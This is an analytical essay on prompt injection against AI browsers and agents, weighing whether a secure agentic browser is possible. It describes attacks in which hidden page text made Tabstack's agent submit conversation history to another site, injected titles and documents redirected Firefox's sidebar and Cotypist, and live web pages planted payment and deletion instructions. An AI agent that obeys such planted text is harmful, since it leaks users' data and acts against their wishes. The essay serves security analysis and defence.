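*Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology". Schneier argues that models can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that nobody can block the attacks as a class because the number of possible attacks is infinite. He thinks a solution needs new basic science. David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, and Zenity's Michael Bargury calls the weakness inherent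 to agentic systems. Even OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The conclusion that "no secure browser is possible" also requires that a deceived model can always do serious harm, but whether it can depends on the code around the model. Schneier was commenting on CometJacking, which is a poor example for his argument because Comet's own code passed a link's text to the model as the user's question. Perplexity could have used existing techniques to make the user confirm that question.

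Willison doubts the whole category for a more practical reason. He writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will keep looking for a way past any safeguard that usually works. He also distrusts OpenAI's goal that people should trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, but an AI system can't be held accountable in that way. However, he called logged-out mode "very smart" and uses a similar arrangement himself, so his objection applies mainly to agents with access to the user's accounts.

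### The same weakness in later products

The 2025 flaws seem to be more than mistakes by four vendors, since products built later and differently were also vulnerable. In June 2026, Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reported attacks on two very different products. Tabstack is a cloud service from Mozilla that developers use to add a web-browsing agent to their own software. Cotypist is a Mac program that suggests the user's next words and runs its model entirely on the user's computer.

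The researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page. Hidden text on the page sent the agent to a form on another domain, where it submitted the conversation history. The agent never wrote the summary. Its reasoning log contains no sign of suspicion and describes the form as part of the summarising, so the hidden text appears to have worked by misrepresenting how to do the real task. The attack stole the conversation but didn't use a logged-in account.

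An instruction in a local document made Cotypist suggest "BANANA" to someone typing about the weather in London. Brave also wrote that the attack brought up the user's login details as suggestions, though elsewhere in the post it describes this only as a risk. Running the model locally didn't prevent the injection, but the damage was smaller because Cotypist can't send anything by itself and the user has to press Tab to accept a suggestion.

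Firefox's chatbot sidebar had a related problem. CyberInsider's *Firefox AI chatbot feature exposed users to email theft risk* reports that the security company ERNW hid instructions in a long page title, which Firefox inserted into a prompt it wrote on the user's behalf. This is a user-channel failure, like those in Comet's links and the Atlas omnibox. Mozilla responded by limiting the length of titles in these prompts. This leaves attackers less room for instructions, but the chatbot still receives the title as part of the user's request.

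The widest test was the puzzle attack described earlier, which LayerX published in June 2026 as BioShocking. It worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX gives no success rates, and it lists the fix for Claude's extension as "Patch failed".

LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025 and to OpenAI and Fellou on 30 October, nine days after Atlas was released. None of the attacks on Atlas that researchers published in 2025 took data from a logged-in account. But unless LayerX changed its attack after submitting it, it could already make Atlas and Fellou take such data that October. OpenAI's decision to fix the problem gives this some support, though LayerX is the only source for the dates.

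These results make it hard to blame the first proposed cause on a careless company or one unusual browser. They are weaker evidence about whether a secure version is possible, because none of the products had strong limits in code when researchers attacked them.

#### Mozilla's answer

Mozilla's repair of Tabstack is the best answer to Schneier among these cases. *Hardening AI Web Agents* accepts that nobody can guarantee a model is immune to prompt injection. Mozilla's engineers therefore assumed that planted text would sometimes fool the model, and tried to stop a fooled model from sending data out.

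They put what they call an action firewall between the model's decisions and the browser. It checks what kind of field the agent is trying to fill, where the value came from and whether a person approved it. The agent may use search boxes, date pickers and similar controls, but may submit them only to the current page's host. The code stops the agent from automatically filling free-text or sensitive fields, and from submitting a form that contains data it entered without approval.

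These hard boundaries would stop the original attack even if the model followed every instruction on the page. Mozilla also wrapped web content in tags that mark it as external and called this protection "structural, not learned". The tagging is structural because code adds the tags, but the protection still depends on the model treating the tagged content as external.

Mozilla confirmed the flaw the day after Brave reported it, on 13 May 2026, and deployed the fix on 1 June. Brave verified the fix, but neither company lists the variants Brave tried. A variant that puts the form on the malicious page itself would be worth testing, because Mozilla treats a start address supplied by the caller as consent to interact with that site, and in a request for a summary that address may belong to the attacker. The firewall deals with forms, but data can also leave in the address of a page the agent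 opens.

The protection limits what the agent can do. Before Tabstack could complete a shop's returns form without a person's approval, a developer would normally have to list the shop's host as trusted. Mozilla's design is evidence that a secure version is possible for a narrow task, such as a summary. Nobody has yet shown a safe and comparably useful design for an agent that can run any errand in any account. Schneier is probably right about current models, but his argument doesn't establish what a browser can prevent.

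### What vendors knew before release

The claim that the flaw was known depends on when people began discussing it. Willison noted that OpenAI's public admission came three years after people started talking about prompt injection. By summer 2025, all four vendors could have read about the general problem, and some had been warned about their own products.

| Product | Release | Warnings by then |
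|---|---|---|
| Comet | 9 July 2025, then free to everyone on 2 October | Before July, an audit that took Gmail messages through page summaries; before October, reports from Brave and LayerX |
| Fellou | April 2025, then the Concept Edition on 2 September | Before September, Brave's report of the visible-text attack on 20 August |
| Opera Neon | First users on 30 September 2025, then open sale on 11 December | Before September's release, Brave's public account of the Comet attack; before December, Brave's report on Neon itself |
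| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | OpenAI's own testing, and Brave's public account of the Comet attack |

The case for calling these browsers insecure by design is strongest for Perplexity's Comet. Before launch, Perplexity's own auditors had shown that a page could make the agent read a user's email and send it elsewhere. Perplexity then made Comet free to everyone the day after Chaikin and Kaul Sahib reported the screenshot attack. Its best defence is that it had fixed the exploits its auditors found, but it left the agent able to open a mailbox while writing a summary.

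Fellou released its Concept Edition 13 days after Brave's report. The company had received a warning, but it may not have known about the flaw at release, because Brave's timeline doesn't show whether anyone there had read the report by then. Opera had fixed the demonstrated attack before it put Neon on open sale.

OpenAI knew about the problem and said so. In a statement that Willison quoted at length, Stuckey also predicted that adversaries would "spend significant time and resources" on attacking the agent. The company released Atlas anyway, with the safeguards described earlier. The best argument for this is that a vendor learns from real use and can respond centrally when it sees a new attack. Willison liked this part of the plan because monitoring the whole user base should limit how long a new attack works. The first victims would still be harmed, however, and a warning in an announcement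 gives them little protection.

Brave's Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wrote that agentic browsing will be "inherently dangerous" until safety improves across all browsers, and in the same post promised details of Brave's plans to bring it to more than 100 million users. The two statements are compatible because they were criticising the architectures on the market and thought a better one was possible. In June 2026, Brave wrote that prompt injection can't be fully solved in current language models, and that it was adding structural separation, least privilege and control of information flow to its own defences. This is consistent with the earlier post, but it is also convenient for a company that wants its future agent to look safer than its competitors'. Brave could make the claim easier to judge by publishing its agent's permissions and the results of attacks on it.

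### Did the defaults expose users?

In a December 2025 report, the advisory firm Gartner warned that "default AI browser settings prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes the analysts as saying that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

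The 2025 attacks on Comet and Neon fit Gartner's description. Brave's demonstrations used ordinary requests for a summary, and Brave mentions no setting that the user had to loosen first. Logging in to Gmail or an Opera account is a normal part of using a browser. A default that confined the agent to the open page during a summary would have stopped both thefts. CometJacking is less clear, because the user had to connect Gmail or a calendar before the assistant could read it.

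The claim of insecure design is weaker for Atlas. Users had to choose agent mode, and the University of Washington's tests suggest that the agent started logged out, at least by early 2026. But once users gave the agent access to an account, they had to decide which sites and tasks were safe, which Willison considered an unfair burden for almost anyone.

A stricter default helps only if it controls something that code can enforce. Brave attacked Tabstack while its optional guardrail was off. That guardrail was a plain-language instruction to the agent, so turning it on would have added one more instruction for the model to weigh against those on the page.

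Gartner also based its advice on risks that better protection against prompt injection wouldn't remove. Infosecurity Magazine lists agents that book the wrong flights, employees who have an agent complete their security training, and company data sent to a cloud AI service. The analysts thought that eliminating every risk was unlikely and that organisations with a low risk tolerance might need to keep blocking the browsers for longer.

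Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans are rarely sustainable. He recommended assessing the AI services behind each browser, which Gartner also allows as a way to reduce the risk. Will Tran of Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that this is very hard because vendors won't let customers audit a proprietary model. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, suggested limiting the sites an AI browser can reach. That seems more practical, since a company can enforce it without understanding the model. A temporary ban was reasonable advice for a bank in December 2025, but it has little relevance to someone who wants an agent to compare laptops in a browser that isn't signed in to any accounts.

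### Could the risk be low anyway?

A browser can have a design flaw that rarely hurts anyone. Opera roughly argued this when it called the Neon attack low risk. OpenAI made a broader version of the argument in its December 2025 post. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which society also can't eliminate, and aimed to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly".

An attacker expects to make *Npv* − *C*, where *N* is the number of agents that read a malicious page before the vendor blocks it, *p* is the probability that each attack succeeds, *v* is the value of each success, and *C* is the cost of developing the attack. OpenAI's training lowers *p* and raises *C*, while monitoring lowers *N*. With invented figures of 100,000 readings, a 1% success rate and $50 per success, the attack brings in $50,000. At a 0.1% success rate, it brings in $5,000, which may no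 longer cover *C*. Willison's 99% objection still applies to an attacker who wants one particular person's files and will pay a lot for them.

The comparison with scams is imperfect because a scammer usually has to persuade each victim separately, whereas an injection refined against one copy of an agent may work on many others. Banks also limit losses from scams by capping, delaying and sometimes reversing payments, measures that work even after the victim has been fooled. If OpenAI wants prompt injection to resemble ordinary fraud, it needs similar limits on its agents as well as better training.

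#### Attempts on live websites

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of injections on live websites, covering 12 cases and 22 techniques. One site had instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes, and a third to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A page selling fake military glasses contained 24 injection attempts, apparently meant to make an AI reviewer approve its advertisement.

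Unit 42 wrote that attackers are now actively using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. Its study documents attempts, but the researchers had little visibility into which payloads worked, so they rated severity by the attacker's intent. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent ever read it. The most common aim, in 28.6% of the detections, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed review system in the advertisement case, and it reports no confirmed loss in the other cases.

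According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Zscaler also documented two prompt injection campaigns, one posing as software documentation to run a payment scam and one impersonating a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Forcepoint found ten payloads, and its researcher Mayur Sewani said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that a browser AI that "can only summarize is low-risk".

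Searches of the public web also miss some of the channels most useful to attackers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google drew on a store of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month but left out social media. A crawl of the public web would not normally include emails, private messages or calendar invitations either, and these carried several of the demonstrated attacks. A successful theft may also go unnoticed because the user sees an ordinary-looking answer. The lack of confirmed victims in the Unit 42 study is therefore weak evidence that people are safe, but it is a good reason not to describe a proof of concept, or a prompt injection found on a website, as a successful crime.

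### What is still on offer

| Product | Status in December 2026 | Safeguards last described |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Withdrawn on 9 August; similar features in ChatGPT's Chrome extension | Approval for each site, and lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| Comet | Still in use in late November | A block on local files, optional site blocks, confirmation of sensitive actions |
| Opera Neon | Unclear; on open sale from December 2025 | The October 2025 fix and built-in protections that Opera didn't detail |
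| Fellou | Unclear | Some resistance to hidden text, according to Brave |

Atlas is gone, but OpenAI still offers AI that can act in a user's browser. On 15 October 2026, it expanded its Chrome extension so that ChatGPT can fill in forms, send messages and download files. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the extension can, with permission, act on sites where the user is signed in, such as Gmail. The extension is available on every ChatGPT plan and has about 7 million users, whereas agent mode in Atlas began as a preview for some paying customers.

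According to Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser*, the extension asks users to approve each site, lets them set lists of allowed and blocked sites, and asks explicitly before reading their browsing history. If ordinary code enforces the lists, an injected instruction can't send the agent to the user's bank unless the user has allowed that site. But a user who allows Gmail for a useful task still exposes the agent to everyone who can email them.

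Perplexity made Comet's browser control depend on paid "Computer" credits in September 2026, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026). This may reduce the number of people who use the agent, but it isn't a security measure. In late November, Comet users sued the company, alleging that it kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The lawsuit concerns privacy, not prompt injection, but if the allegation is true, it is a reason to ask for outside tests of Comet's other controls too.

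With no recorded reply to either Brave or LayerX, Fellou has left the least public evidence of the four vendors that it repaired anything.

### The comparison with early web browsers

A defender of these products could point out that ordinary browsers also shipped before their defences were ready, and that few people now think the web should have waited. Netscape added scripts to web pages in the mid-1990s, and browser makers spent decades dealing with the consequences. Chrome didn't introduce its sandbox, which limits what a compromised page can do to the computer, until 2008. In 2020, long after request forgery had become a familiar attack, it began withholding cookies by default from many requests that one site triggers on another.

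Stuckey made a similar comparison with the computer viruses of the early 2000s and hoped that people would learn to use agents responsibly. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses. He thought efforts against viruses had gone better on phones, where the system tightly restricts what software can do. A browser sandbox applies similar restrictions because its designers assume that an attacker will sometimes take control of the code that displays a page. It is encouraging that Mozilla made the same assumption about Tabstack's model.

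But a sandbox can stop a page from opening a file without evaluating the reason for the request. An agent often has to judge whether the user would want to share an order number with a particular shop, and a rule in code can't always decide that. Early browser makers also had less to protect, because people didn't yet use one program to log in to their bank accounts, medical records and work email. The agentic browsers of 2025 had access to all of these at launch.

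The AI browser vendors of 2025 also started with better defences than Netscape did. Comet and Atlas are built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, which already had a sandbox and a same-origin policy. Their makers then added an agent that could carry data from one site to another, which the same-origin policy prevents a script on a page from doing.
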